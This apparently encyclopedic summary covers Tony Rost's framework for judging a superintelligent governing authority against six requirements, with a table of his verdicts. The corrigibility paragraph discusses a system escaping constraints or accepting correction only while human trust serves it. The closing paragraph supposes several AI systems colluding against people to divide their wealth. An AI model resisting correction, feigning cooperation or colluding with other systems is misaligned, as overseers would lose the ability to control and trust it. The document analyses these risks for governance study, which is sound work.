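Tony Rost's framework is meant to identify what would still be wrong with a superintelligent authority even if it sincerely tried to carry out its mandate. His paper has appeared as both *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* and *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (2026). In the order he imagines, people can override or dissolve the system at the top, and its authority lapses unless they renew it periodically. He treats each of the framework's six requirements as necessary.

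| Requirement | What it asks | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens follow the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can citizens stop it from interfering at will? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels cannot? | Fails, but better design may help |
| Resilience | Can the order survive its failure? | Fails, but better design may help |
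| Accountability | Can anyone judge and punish its conduct? | Depends largely on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress, and contested |

Rost contrasts a superintelligent system with a central bank to show how safeguards that are normally independent could fail together. A central bank may be hard to understand, but legislators can still question its governor and later choose someone else. People would have to judge work they cannot follow to read a superintelligent system's reasons, question it or decide whether to replace it, so these three safeguards together would be no better than one.

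He finds a dilemma in corrigibility, which asks a system to accept constraints that it could overcome. The system might truly value those constraints, but then people must already have solved the problem of giving it the right values. Its design might make escape impossible, but nobody has demonstrated such a design for a system that capable. It might be too weak to escape, but then it is not the system he set out to study. He also leaves open the possibility that the system would accept correction because keeping people's trust helped it to govern. That would restore mutual dependence, but only while their trust was useful to it.

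One objection is that Rost's standards come from theories about human government, so a superhuman ruler was bound to fail them. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. He finds, for instance, that central banks largely satisfy accountability, while emergency powers strain corrigibility. This reply works well for most of the framework but less well for non-domination. Rost takes that idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. A singleton that nobody can resist has such power almost by definition.

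The verdict on legitimacy is less certain. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot yet inspect from reasoning that no human could understand even with full access. Better tools could solve the first problem, and if they improved enough to explain a superintelligent system's decisions, the legitimacy problem would become a technical one. Rost's follow-up, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), applies the six requirements to existing AI governance arrangements and argues that remedies based on disclosure fail against the strongest kinds of opacity.

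Rost suggests that several AI systems with different goals might check one another, which would reduce the danger of a single failure and the power of any one system. Like the units in de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, each system would have to act against one that overreached, even when it had lost nothing itself. Developers could train the systems separately and require all of them to approve an irreversible measure, such as dissolving a unit's government. But the systems might coordinate against the units if they could gain more by dividing the units' wealth among themselves than by keeping the charter.
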